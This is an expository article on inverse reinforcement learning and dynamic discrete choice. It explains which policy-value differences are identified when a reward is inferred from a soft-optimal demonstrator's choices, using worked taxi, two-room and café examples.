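# Comparing policies with a reward inferred from demonstrations: which value differences are identified and which values are not

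## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and why many rewards fit

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what a decision-maker wants from a record of its behaviour. The record lists the situations that a person or machine faced and the choice made in each. A reward function assigns a number to every choice in every situation. Analysts assume that the decision-maker acts to collect a large total of these numbers over time, and they look for a reward function that would explain the record. Economists study the same problem under the name "dynamic discrete choice". *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. Its examples include the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and a large set of Google Maps trips, from which researchers inferred how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

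An inferred reward can be used to compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A taxi firm might ask whether its drivers would do better, by their own standards, under one routing rule or another. But behaviour never identifies a single reward. A family of reward functions predicts exactly the same choices, and more data from the same setting will not distinguish between them. Some policy comparisons have the same result for every reward function in the family, while others depend on which one the analyst picks. Telling these cases apart requires an exact description of the family.

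### States, actions and values

Suppose a GPS unit records a taxi driver's trips. At each junction, the *state* s is everything relevant to the driver's next decision: the car's location, the destination, the time and the traffic. The *action* a is the turn the driver takes. The *transition law* P gives the probability of each next state s', given the current state and action. For example, a turn onto the bridge might lead to a clear road or a traffic jam. The reward r(s,a) is the driver's immediate net benefit from that turn in that state, a single number that combines fuel, time, stress and the view. The GPS unit logs states, actions and next states, but not rewards.

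A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The driver's own rule, which produced the data, is the *behaviour policy* π0. Other policies are candidates for comparison, such as a rule that always avoids the bridge. Rewards that arrive later count for less, and the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much less. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. The *policy value* is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following π, starting in state s:

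V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The *Q-function* Q^π(s,a) is the same sum when the first action is a and the policy chooses every later action, so it equals r(s,a) + γE[V^π(s')]. Here and below, E[·] around a function of s' averages over the next state that P produces from s and a. The *advantage* of an action, Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), is the value of starting with that action minus the policy's average value in that state.

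### A model of imperfect choice

A driver who maximized value exactly would always take the same turn in the same state, barring ties, but real drivers vary. Exact maximization is also a poor basis for inference, because the choices then reveal only which action is best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out two degenerate rewards that fit. A constant reward fits any behaviour because it makes every action optimal. A reward that gives any positive amount for the observed action and zero for the rest also fits.

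Much of the literature therefore assumes a *soft-optimal* demonstrator, who picks better actions more often without always picking the best:

π0(a|s) = exp(Q†(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(Q†(s,b)),

where

Q†(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V†(s')] and V†(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q†(s,b)).

The second line is the *soft Bellman equation*, and V† is the demonstrator's *soft optimal value*. The log of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum. It is at least the largest Q† in the state and exceeds it by at most the log of the number of actions. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that each bounded reward has exactly one solution Q†, and so leads to exactly one policy. If a state offers two turns whose Q† values differ by 1, the driver takes the turn with the higher value 73% of the time. If the values differ by 3, the driver takes it 95% of the time.

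Taking logs of the choice rule gives an identity on which nearly everything below depends:

log π0(a|s) = Q†(s,a) − V†(s).

A fuller version of the model has a temperature that sets how noisy the choices are. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves behaviour unchanged, so by convention analysts set the temperature to 1. Rewards and values are then measured in units of choice noise, and converting them to minutes or dollars requires outside information.

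There are two explanations for why someone would choose this way. The usual one in machine learning is *maximum-entropy* control. The agent maximizes reward plus the entropy of its policy, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. In a given state, it chooses the action probabilities q that maximize Σ q(a)Q†(s,a) + H(q). Setting the derivative for each action to zero, with a multiplier η for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, gives Q†(s,a) − log q(a) − 1 − η = 0. So q(a) is proportional to exp(Q†(s,a)), and substituting this back gives a maximum of V†(s).

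Economists model these choices with *utility shocks*. At each junction, every turn carries an extra payoff ε(a) that the driver sees and the analyst does not, such as a sudden wish for coffee from a shop on one of the streets. The driver takes the turn with the largest Q†(s,a) + ε(a), so the choice is not random from the driver's point of view. In this model, the shocks are independent across actions and over time and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. The probability that all the totals are below x is then a product of Gumbel distribution functions, which equals exp(−e^(−x) Σ_b exp(Q†(s,b))). The largest total therefore also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted by V†(s). The probability that a given action has the largest total follows the same exponential formula as before. If the shocks have mean zero, the expected payoff of the best option is V†(s),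 and a nonzero mean adds a constant that does not affect choices.

In the shock model, the average shock on the occasions when the driver takes action a equals −log π0(a|s). For a turn that the driver takes one time in a hundred, this is about 4.6 units. Averaging over actions gives the entropy of the policy, so the bonus in the entropy model equals the expected benefit of the shocks. Kang concludes that the two models cannot be distinguished from records of states and actions. Rawat and Rust find the entropy explanation odd for people, since it is unclear why anyone should care how random their own policy is. It may be literally true of a machine trained with an entropy bonus. Under either model, the soft value V† includes this extra term, unlike the policy value defined earlier.

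The economists got there first. John Rust, co-author of that survey, extended Daniel McFadden's logit model of one-off choices to decisions with later consequences in 1987, with the replacement of bus engines as the application. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used the fact that

log π0(a|s) − log π0(b|s) = Q†(s,a) − Q†(s,b),

which lets an analyst read differences in long-run value straight off the choice frequencies, without solving the decision-maker's planning problem again for every candidate reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, for demonstrators who optimize exactly. Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought in maximum entropy in 2008 and 2010 and so arrived at the economists' choice rule by another road.

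### What the choices leave open

If the GPS record never ended and every state and action kept recurring, the share of times the driver takes each turn in each state would converge to π0, and the share of times each next state follows a given state and action would converge to P. An analyst would then know π0 and P exactly. A quantity is *identified* if, given π0 and P, it has the same value under every reward that fits the behaviour and the assumed choice model. More data of this kind cannot determine a quantity that is not identified.

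The set-up also assumes that the driver's beliefs about traffic match the actual transition law, an assumption economists call rational expectations, and that the analyst knows the discount factor γ. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) treat γ as given in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, because recovering it from choices requires additional assumptions or information.

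The Hotz–Miller equation shows that differences in Q† between actions in the same state are identified. The level is not. Add the same number to Q† for every action in a state and it cancels from the top and bottom of the choice rule. To turn this into a statement about rewards, pick any bounded function c of the state, which we can call a *state potential*, and define

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) − γE[c(s')].

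This is *potential shaping*. To see that behaviour stays the same, try Q†(s,a) + c(s) as the new Q-function. The smoothed maximum in the next state becomes V†(s') + c(s'). The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation is then

r(s,a) + c(s) − γE[c(s')] + γE[V†(s') + c(s')] = Q†(s,a) + c(s),

so the guess solves the equation, and the solution is unique. Every action in state s has gained the same c(s), and the choice probabilities do not move. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) contains the same shift of the soft Q-function as a lemma, with the opposite sign convention for the potential.

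A driver can be rewarded for being somewhere without this changing where the driver goes. Let the potential c be 5 on the riverside road and zero everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. Every action on that road then earns 5 more, and every action certain to lead there earns 4.5 less, which is the discounted value of receiving 5 one step later. Staying on the road therefore adds 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 per step. Staying forever adds 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in total, the same as leaving at once. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common misstatement that going round in a loop generates no shaping reward. Individual steps in a loop can earn shaping reward, as staying on the road does here, but the discounted total from a given starting state is the same for every policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*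 (2024) describes the potential as credit attached to each starting state.

So every c gives a reward that fits. It remains to show that nothing else does. Suppose two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same π0, and write V₁ and V₂ for their soft values. The log identity holds for both:

log π0(a|s) = r₁(s,a) + γE[V₁(s')] − V₁(s) = r₂(s,a) + γE[V₂(s')] − V₂(s).

Rearranging gives r₁ − r₂ = c(s) − γE[c(s')] with c = V₁ − V₂, which is potential shaping. Kang credits the result for the economists' model to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, and the entropy version to Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions over a finite horizon. In this version, if the analyst sees only the demonstrator's trajectories, the reward can be anything in states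 the demonstrator never reaches.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, introduced potential shaping to reinforcement learning and proved that it preserves the optimal policy for agents that optimize exactly. It also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may change the optimal policy, apart from one that rescales the original reward by a positive factor. People often credit the paper with the whole result above, but that result is for soft-optimal agents. In one particular environment, many other rewards can leave an exact optimizer's best action unchanged, as Cao and colleagues stress. The soft-optimal model leaves only potential shaping, even for a single, fixed transition law, because choice frequencies reveal how much better one action is than another, as well as which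 is best. This also rules out rescaling, because with the temperature fixed at 1, doubling the rewards would in general make the driver's choices visibly less random.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With S states and A actions, there are SA rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so behaviour supplies only S(A − 1) independent numbers. The remaining S unknowns match the values of c, one per state. A road network with 1,000 states and three turns in each has 3,000 unknown rewards, but a perfect record of the driver's choices supplies only 2,000 independent numbers. Cao and colleagues show that for any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward under which the demonstrator behaves as observed and has v as the soft value, so the choices alone contain no information about how well off the demonstrator is in a given state.

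### The log of the policy as a reward

One member of the family is r0(s,a) = log π0(a|s). To check this, assume the soft value is zero everywhere. Then Q† is just r0, and the smoothed maximum in any state is log Σ_a π0(a|s) = log 1 = 0, as assumed. The choice rule then gives exp(log π0(a|s)) = π0(a|s), which is the observed behaviour. The only requirement is that every action has positive probability, since log 0 is not finite.

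The log identity shows how r0 relates to the true reward. Writing out Q† gives

r0(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V†(s')] − V†(s),

which is potential shaping with c = −V†. In words, r0 is the immediate reward, plus the discounted soft value of where the action leads, minus the soft value of where the demonstrator already is. Kang calls this quantity the soft advantage.

For example, suppose a driver at a depot chooses between the riverside road and the ring road. On either road, the driver then picks a lane, and the trip ends. Choosing a road gives no immediate reward, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9.

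| Where the driver is | Action | True reward r | Probability of the action | r0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Riverside road | 0 | 0.973 | −0.03 |
| Depot | Ring road | 0 | 0.027 | −3.63 |
| Riverside road | Left lane | 5 | 0.731 | −0.31 |
| Riverside road | Right lane | 4 | 0.269 | −1.31 |
| Ring road | Left lane | 1 | 0.731 | −0.31 |
| Ring road | Right lane | 0 | 0.269 | −1.31 |

The driver gets 4 more units of reward on the riverside road, whichever lane they take. Yet r0 has the same entries for both roads, because the driver splits between the lanes in the same proportions on each. The preference for the riverside road appears one step earlier, at the depot, where r0 is 3.6 higher for the turn towards the river even though both turns give the same immediate reward. The 3.6 is the 4 units discounted once. Someone who read r0 as a list of the driver's likes would wrongly conclude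 that the driver enjoys turning towards the river and is indifferent between the roads.

This is why van der Laan and colleagues call r0 a *pseudo-reward*. It can replace the reward in certain calculations, but it is a poor description of what the demonstrator wants. It is never positive, since it is the log of a probability. Every state has a soft value of zero under r0, so r0 doesn't show which states are good to be in. It also combines immediate and future rewards. For example, a driver who hates paying tolls but takes the toll road to save time will have a high r0 for the toll road. Rawat and Rust call the log policy a "trivial estimator" of the reward, one that fits observed behaviour perfectly but differs from the true reward.

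*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action positive probability can be rationalized in this way. Even if a driver chose turns by rolling dice, some r0 would fit the driver's behaviour exactly. So the perfect fit is no evidence that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, and the formula linking r0 to r and V† holds only if the demonstrator is. Whether real drivers or robot operators come close to soft-optimality is an empirical question.

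A 2018 paper on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, by Justin Fu and colleagues, contains a related observation about the log policy, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) made the log policy the starting point for recovering rewards. Estimating π0 is an ordinary classification problem (predict the turn from the state), and taking the log of the estimate gives r0. In the depot example, the riverside road followed by the left lane beats the ring road followed by the left lane by 3.6 in total discounted reward, whether we use the r column or the r0 column. The 2025 paper proves that r and r0 give the same value difference between any two policies, provided the transition law and the discount factor stay the same.

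## What can be proved when the environment stays the same

The rewards r and r0 give the same value difference between two policies that start in the same state. The proof is short and shows where each assumption is used. This result is the first theorem in a paper that van der Laan and colleagues posted in December 2025 and revised in November 2026. It is also Theorem 2 of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*.

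### Why the unknown part cancels

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the pseudo-reward equals the true reward plus two terms that involve the unknown soft value V†:

r0(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V†(s')] − V†(s).

Now follow any policy π from a starting state s₀ and add up the discounted pseudo-rewards. On average, the first three steps contribute these unknown terms:

- step 0: γV†(s₁) − V†(s₀)
- step 1: γ²V†(s₂) − γV†(s₁)
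- step 2: γ³V†(s₃) − γ²V†(s₂)

The positive term on each line cancels the negative term on the next, so the sum telescopes. After T steps, only γ^T V†(s_T) − V†(s₀) is left. The first of these shrinks to zero as T grows, because V† is bounded and γ is below 1. With the reward written as a subscript, the result is

V^π_{r0}(s) = V^π_r(s) − V†(s).

The correction V†(s) depends on where the policy starts and not on what the policy does. For two policies π₁ and π₂ with the same start, it drops out of the difference:

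V^{π₁}_{r0}(s) − V^{π₂}_{r0}(s) = V^{π₁}_r(s) − V^{π₂}_r(s).

This equality is exact and holds even for policies very different from the demonstrator's. The policy π can be deterministic, favour actions that the demonstrator rarely took, or depend on the whole history of the trip, because the cancellation does not involve how π picks its actions.

Van der Laan and colleagues prove the theorem by another route. They write down the equation that defines the Q-function of π under r0, substitute the formula for r0, and find that Q^π_{r0}(s,a) + V†(s) solves the corresponding equation for the true reward. That equation has only one bounded solution, so

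Q^π_{r0}(s,a) = Q^π_r(s,a) − V†(s).

Every action in a state therefore loses the same amount, so advantages are the same under r0 and r. The version of the result in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* covers every reward that fits the behaviour. Each such reward is r0 shaped by some state potential c. It shifts the value of every policy at state s by c(s), so all these rewards give the same value differences between policies. The log policy is the one of these rewards that an analyst can compute without solving a planning problem.

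The proof uses soft-optimality only to obtain the formula for r0. The transition law matters because the term E[V†(s')] averages over next states using the P of the demonstrations, and it cancels against the following step only if the policy's transitions follow the same P. A different discount factor would also leave a remainder at every step. If the starting state is random, the correction is the average of V† over the starting distribution, so the two policies must share that distribution.

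### An example with two rooms

Suppose a building has a left room and a right room. Each room has two buttons, "go left" and "go right", and the one pressed determines the player's room at the next step. The player earns 1 for every step spent in the right room, whichever button they press there, and nothing in the left room. The discount factor is 0.9.

Both rooms offer the same buttons with the same consequences, so the soft value of the right room exceeds that of the left room by the reward of 1. In either room, "go right" is then worth 0.9 more than "go left", so a soft-optimal player presses "go right" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.9)) = 0.711. In both rooms, the pseudo-reward is log 0.711 = −0.341 for "go right" and log 0.289 = −1.241 for "go left".

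One policy always goes right and another always goes left, both starting in the left room. Always going right earns nothing on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. Always going left earns 0. Under the pseudo-reward, the first policy earns −0.341 per step, for a value of −3.41, and the second has a value of −12.41. The difference is 9 under both rewards, because each pseudo-value is the true value minus the soft value of the left room, 12.41.

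The player's behaviour is also consistent with other rewards. Perhaps the right room is neutral and the left room is unpleasant, with a reward of −1 per step. Or the player might not care about rooms and just like pressing "go right", which gives 0.9 per press. Under each of these rewards, a soft-optimal player presses "go right" 71.1% of the time. The table compares the values of three policies under these rewards: always going right, always going left, and the player's behaviour policy.

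| Starting in the left room | Right room pays 1 | Left room costs 1 | "Go right" pays 0.9 | Pseudo-reward r0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of always going right | 9 | −1 | 9 | −3.41 |
| Value of always going left | 0 | −10 | 0 | −12.41 |
| Value of the behaviour policy | 6.40 | −3.60 | 6.40 | −6.01 |
| Always right minus always left | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Always right minus behaviour policy | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
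| The same gain as a percentage of the behaviour policy's value | 41% | −72% | 41% | −43% |
| Extra value of always going right if the start moves to the right room | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rows for value differences match across all four rewards, but those for levels and percentages do not. Two of the percentages are negative even though the change is an improvement, because their starting values are negative.

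### Which quantities are identified

Economists face the same problem in models of one-off choices, consumer demand and network formation. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, gives a general test. The test holds all of a model's assumptions fixed and groups together the settings of its unknowns that imply the same distribution of data. A quantity can be identified only if it is constant within every group. If two settings in a group give it different values, both values fit the assumptions and the data, however much data is collected.

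Gao stresses that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because a model can have other gaps. Here it is also sufficient, because an analyst who knows π0, P and γ, and who sets the temperature to 1, knows every reward that fits. The analyst can calculate any quantity that is the same for all of these rewards from just one of them, such as r0.

| Quantity | Effect of adding a state potential c | Identified? |
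|---|---|---|
| Value difference between two policies with the same start | c(s) cancels | Yes |
| Advantage of an action under a given policy | c(s) cancels | Yes |
| Ranking of policies with the same start, including which is best | None | Yes |
| The demonstrator's choices after losing an action | None | Yes |
| Value of a single policy, and whether it is positive | Shifts by c(s) | No |
| Percentage gain from switching policies | The denominator shifts by c(s) | No |
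| Value of one starting state compared with another | Shifts by the difference in c | No |

*Levels and signs.* As Section 1 explained, any function of the state can serve as the soft value, so behaviour does not show whether the demonstrator's situation is good or bad. The player who enjoys the right room and the player who dislikes the left room produce the same record. Likewise, a record of a taxi driver's turns cannot show whether driving a taxi is better than not driving one. It could if quitting were among the recorded actions, because we would then be comparing two policies with the same start.

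A percentage gain divides an identified difference by an unidentified level. Gao compares this with a temperature rise from 1°C to 11°C, which is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvins. In the two-room example, the analyst can report that always going right beats the player's own policy by 2.60 units, but "41% better" depends on where the analyst put zero. Choosing a zero by convention does not solve this. Gao proves that a convention that only picks one member of each group leaves the set of possible values for the original quantity unchanged.

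*Starting states.* Suppose a taxi firm wants to know whether its drivers prefer to start their shifts at the airport or at the station. The drivers' turns show how the routes from each place compare with one another, but the two sets of comparisons have no common baseline, so they don't show which starting place drivers prefer. If drivers sometimes choose between driving to the airport and driving to the station, the firm can compare those two plans from the place where they choose, but that comparison includes the drive itself.

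Van der Laan and colleagues show that the pseudo-reward predicts how a soft-optimal agent would respond if an action were removed, for example if an online platform withdrew an option or a hospital restricted its treatments. Adding c(s) to the long-run value of every remaining action in a state also raises the smoothed maximum over those actions by c(s), so the earlier argument for potential shaping still applies. The analyst solves the soft Bellman equation again with r0 as the reward and without the removed action. The theorem then gives the value difference between the new policy and the old one.

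For instance, suppose the left room loses its "go right" button and becomes a trap. With either r or r0, the equation predicts that the player in the right room will now press "go left" about once in 8,000 presses, instead of 29% of the time. The method does not extend to actions the demonstrator never had, because the record contains no choices involving them and r0 therefore has no entries for them.

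A decision often requires only a ranking of policies. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate show that if the demonstrator is soft-optimal, every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all policies correctly in the original environment. Conversely, they prove that when rewards depend only on the state and action, two rewards that rank all policies the same way can differ only by potential shaping and a positive scale factor. A ranking of all policies, including randomized ones, therefore contains everything the demonstrator's choices reveal about the reward, except its scale relative to the noise in those choices.

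### Units of choice noise

The 9 in the two-room example is in units of choice noise. If the demonstrator's temperature is τ instead of 1, the log identity becomes

τ log π0(a|s) = Q†(s,a) − V†(s),

and every difference computed from r0 equals the true difference divided by τ. A player who earns 10 per step in the right room and has a temperature of 10 behaves exactly like a player who earns 1 and has a temperature of 1. Always going right instead of always going left is worth 90 to the first player and 9 to the second.

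*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that an unknown τ does not change the signs or order of value differences, so policy rankings and the best policy stay the same. Ratios of differences are also unaffected, because τ cancels. From the left room, the player's own policy achieves 6.40 of the 9 units that separate always going left from always going right, or 71% of the possible gain. This percentage is the same for any temperature and any state potential. An analyst can report this kind of percentage, which is measured from a named policy rather than an arbitrary zero.

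The units also make it hard to add gains and losses across people. If one driver would gain 3 units from a new routing rule and another would lose 2, the total is not a gain of 1 unless both drivers have the same temperature. A driver who chooses more erratically has smaller differences in these units even if just as much is at stake for them.

Money can sometimes provide a common scale. In the standard logit model of consumer demand, the same unknown scale multiplies both a shopper's utility and the weight the shopper gives to price. Gao shows that dividing utility by this weight cancels the scale, so a change in consumer surplus, measured in dollars, does not depend on the normalization. The cancellation relies on the form of the model, in particular on utility being linear in money, and Gao warns that it can fail in versions where tastes vary between shoppers. The result applies only to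 changes, because the level of consumer surplus still contains an arbitrary constant.

### Average reward and soft value

The theorem concerns policy value, which leaves out the entropy bonus or, in the economists' version, the utility shocks, and the demonstrator does not maximize it. In the two-room example, always going right beats the player's own policy by 2.60 units, even though the player follows the model exactly. The player gives up some average reward for variety or for the chance to act on passing shocks.

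Soft value counts that return. Cao and colleagues define it for any policy π as the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) − log π(a|s). With r0 as the reward, each step contributes log π0(a|s) − log π(a|s). The average of this over the actions that π takes is minus the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

KL(π‖π0) = Σ_a π(a|s) log[π(a|s)/π0(a|s)],

a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The soft value of π under r0 is therefore

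−E[ KL₀ + γKL₁ + γ²KL₂ + … ],

where KL_t is the divergence between π and π0 in the state that π reaches at step t. Shaping moves soft values by the same amount as policy values, so the soft value of π under the true reward is V†(s) minus this discounted divergence. Soft-value differences are identified for policies with the same start. But no policy can have a higher soft value than π0, so there is no point in using soft value to ask whether the demonstrator could do better. It can only measure how much the demonstrator would lose by switching.

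The two measures can disagree about the same change. Take a single decision with three actions, which the agent chooses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average of r0 is

0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −1.030.

Now remove the third action. A soft-optimal agent keeps the other two in the same proportion, so the new probabilities are 0.625 and 0.375, and the average of r0 rises to

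0.625 log 0.5 + 0.375 log 0.3 = −0.885.

Average reward rises by 0.145, but the entropy of the agent's choices falls by 0.368. Soft value, which was zero because the agent was following π0, therefore falls to log 0.8 = −0.223.

This happens in the shock model because the agent mostly takes the third action when an unusually large shock makes it attractive. The average shock on the occasions when the agent takes an action is −log π0(a|s) (Section 1), which is 1.61 for the third action and 0.69 for the first. Adding these to r0 gives an average total of zero for every action. So although the third action has the lowest reward, it is as good as the others on the occasions when the agent picks it, and removing it forces the agent to take something worse on those occasions. Average reward excludes the shocks, so it reflects only that the agent now avoids a low-reward action.

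In a one-state problem, removing an action raises average reward whenever that action's reward is lower than the average of the actions that remain. If the agent lost the first action instead of the third, average reward would fall by 0.337 and soft value by 0.693. So a positive value difference after removing an option doesn't show that the decision-maker is better off. Soft value is the better measure of the driver's interests if the shocks are real benefits, such as the driver's coffee, while average reward is better if they are slips. We can't tell from the choices alone whether the shocks are benefits or slips.

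### When the demonstrator does not fit the model

r0 fits even a driver who chooses actions by rolling dice, so computing it cannot reveal that a demonstrator is not soft-optimal. If the demonstrator is not soft-optimal, the theorem still holds for r0 and every reward obtained from it by potential shaping, but the demonstrator's real reward may not be among them. The value differences then apply to a hypothetical soft-optimal agent that behaves the same way.

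*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how much error each standard model of choice can tolerate, and reports that researchers widely accept that these models are wrong in most applications. People tend to dislike risk and to discount the future hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones. The soft-optimal model includes neither tendency. A demonstrator may also be unaware of an option. For example, a driver who doesn't know about a shortcut will almost never take it, so r0 will give it a very low reward.

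Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper gives an exact condition for inferring the correct ranking of policies. Suppose an analyst assumes that the demonstrator is soft-optimal with some temperature, but the demonstrator really follows another rule that gives every action positive probability. The inferred ranking is correct for every possible reward only if that rule is also soft-optimal, with a different temperature that may depend on the reward.

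The other rule can be a common one. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their ordinary optimal value, which doesn't count future entropy or shocks. Suppose a diner chooses between two cafés and then, one step later, chooses a dish. Café A has one dish, worth 0, and café B has ten, each worth 1. With γ = 0.9, the Boltzmann-rational diner values café B 0.9 more than café A, goes there 71% of the time, and picks each of its dishes equally often.

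An analyst who assumes soft-optimality expects a long menu to be attractive in itself, because ten dishes offer ten chances of a favourable shock. A soft-optimal diner with these tastes would choose café B 95% of the time. The analyst sees only 71% and concludes that the food there must be worse. Under r0, going to café B and eating any dish is worth log 0.711 + 0.9 log 0.1 = −2.41, and going to café A is worth log 0.289 = −1.24. The analyst therefore ranks café A higher by 1.17 units, although café B is really better by 0.9. Both rules describe a noisy diner who prefers better food, but they lead to opposite rankings of the cafés from the same record.

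Small departures from soft-optimality cause smaller errors. Suppose that log π0(a|s) is always within ε of its soft-optimal value under the true reward. The pseudo-reward is then off by at most ε per step, a policy value by at most ε/(1 − γ), and a value difference by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If every probability is within about 10% of its soft-optimal value, so that ε = 0.1, the error in a value difference is at most 2 units for γ = 0.9 and 20 units for γ = 0.99. A difference of 9 units would keep its sign for γ = 0.9 but might not for γ = 0.99.

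Skalse and Abate have a theorem that seems to contradict this. For any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the soft-optimal one, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce the largest possible error in the inferred reward. But their measure of error ignores the size of a reward and depends only on how it ranks policies, and they note that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero.

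Suppose the player in the two rooms presses "go right" 51% of the time. Always going right is then worth 0.4 units more than always going left. At 49%, it is worth 0.4 units less, so the ranking reverses even though the value difference changes by only 0.8. When a demonstrator is close to indifferent, a small change in how often they choose each action can reverse the sign of the value difference, so a ranking based on a small difference may be unreliable.

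A different difficulty is that no policy can beat a very predictable demonstrator by much under r0. Since r0 is never positive, no policy can have a value above zero. The demonstrator's value is minus the discounted entropy of π0, so no policy can beat the demonstrator by more than that entropy. For the player in the two rooms, the limit is 6.01 units. For a driver who faces two turns at every junction and takes the usual one 99.9% of the time, the limit is 0.08 units with γ = 0.9.

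If we assume soft-optimality, a driver this consistent must have a usual route that is very nearly the best one, so the assumption almost settles the comparison before the analyst makes it. If the driver is really following a habit that made sense before a new bridge opened, the analyst cannot tell this from the value differences.

The method breaks down if the demonstrator never varies. If a player always presses "go right", the pseudo-reward r0 is log 1 = 0 for that button and log 0 = −∞ for "go left". Every policy that ever presses "go left" then has a value of −∞, so the pseudo-reward cannot rank these policies against each other.

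A different formula would not solve this problem, because the demonstrations contain too little information. An optimal demonstrator shows which policies are best but generally not how the others compare. Suppose one reward for this player pays 1 in the right room, as before, and a second is the same except that pressing "go left" in the right room gives −1. Always pressing "go right" is the only optimal policy under both. Always going left is worth 0 under both, starting in the left room. A policy that starts there and switches rooms at every step is worth 4.74 under the first reward and −4.74 under the second, so it is better than always going left under the first and worse under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs of rewards exist in every environment except those with one state and two actions.

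A demonstrator who is almost deterministic falls between these cases. If the player's temperature were 0.1 instead of 1, soft-optimality would still hold and the theorem would still be exact. But the player would press "go left" only about once in 8,100 presses, and the whole comparison would depend on how often that happened. Mistaking a probability of 0.001 for 0.002 changes r0 by 0.69, as much as mistaking 0.4 for 0.8. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* bounds the error in rewards recovered from data. The part of the bound due to estimating π0 grows as one over the square root of the smallest action probability, so making the rarest action a hundred times rarer multiplies that part by ten.

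## What can be proved when dynamics, discounting or horizon change

An analyst may need to compare policies in a setting that differs from the recorded one, for example after a city opens a bridge or an engineer moves a robot from a simulator to a warehouse. The pseudo-reward r0 = log π0 is not generally a safe replacement for r then. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that value differences under another transition law or discount factor generally vary across the rewards that fit the behaviour. The error from using r0 has an exact formula, which shows what causes it and when it disappears.

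### A new transition law

The pseudo-reward of an action includes the future value that the action brought under the original dynamics. At the depot in Section 1, this made the pseudo-reward for turning towards the riverside road 3.6 units higher than for turning towards the ring road. If roadworks now divert both turns onto the ring road, the turns are equally good, but they still differ by 3.6 units under r0.

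To find the error in general, let P* be the new transition law and write (PV†)(s,a) for the average of V†(s') over the next states that P produces. V† is still the demonstrator's soft value in the original environment. The pseudo-reward is

r0(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ(PV†)(s,a) − V†(s).

Under P*, the average soft value of the next state is (P*V†)(s,a) instead. Adding and subtracting it gives

r0(s,a) = r(s,a) + [γ(P*V†)(s,a) − V†(s)] − γ((P*−P)V†)(s,a).

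The discounted sum of the terms in square brackets telescopes to −V†(s₀), exactly as in Section 2. What remains is

V^π_{r0,P*}(s₀) − V^π_{r,P*}(s₀) = −V†(s₀) − γE*[ Σ γ^t ((P*−P)V†)(s_t,a_t) ],

where E* is the expectation when the policy π operates under P*. The term −V†(s₀) is the same for every policy and cancels in a comparison. The sum does not, because it depends on which actions the policy takes and where. It adds up the changes in the future value that those actions bring.

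In the two-room building, the soft value of the right room exceeds that of the left room by 1. Suppose an electrician swaps the wires so that "go right" leads to the left room and "go left" leads to the right room. Then (P*−P)V† is −1 for every press of "go right" and +1 for every press of "go left". Apart from the common offset of −12.41, the pseudo-value of always pressing "go right" is 9 too high, and that of always pressing "go left" is 9 too low. The table shows the value of always pressing "go right" minus the value of always pressing "go left", starting in the left room.

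| Change | If the right room pays 1 | If pressing "go right" pays 0.9 | Under r0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| "Go right" leads to the left room half the time | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Buttons swapped | −9 | 9 | 9 |
| Future rewards discounted at 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

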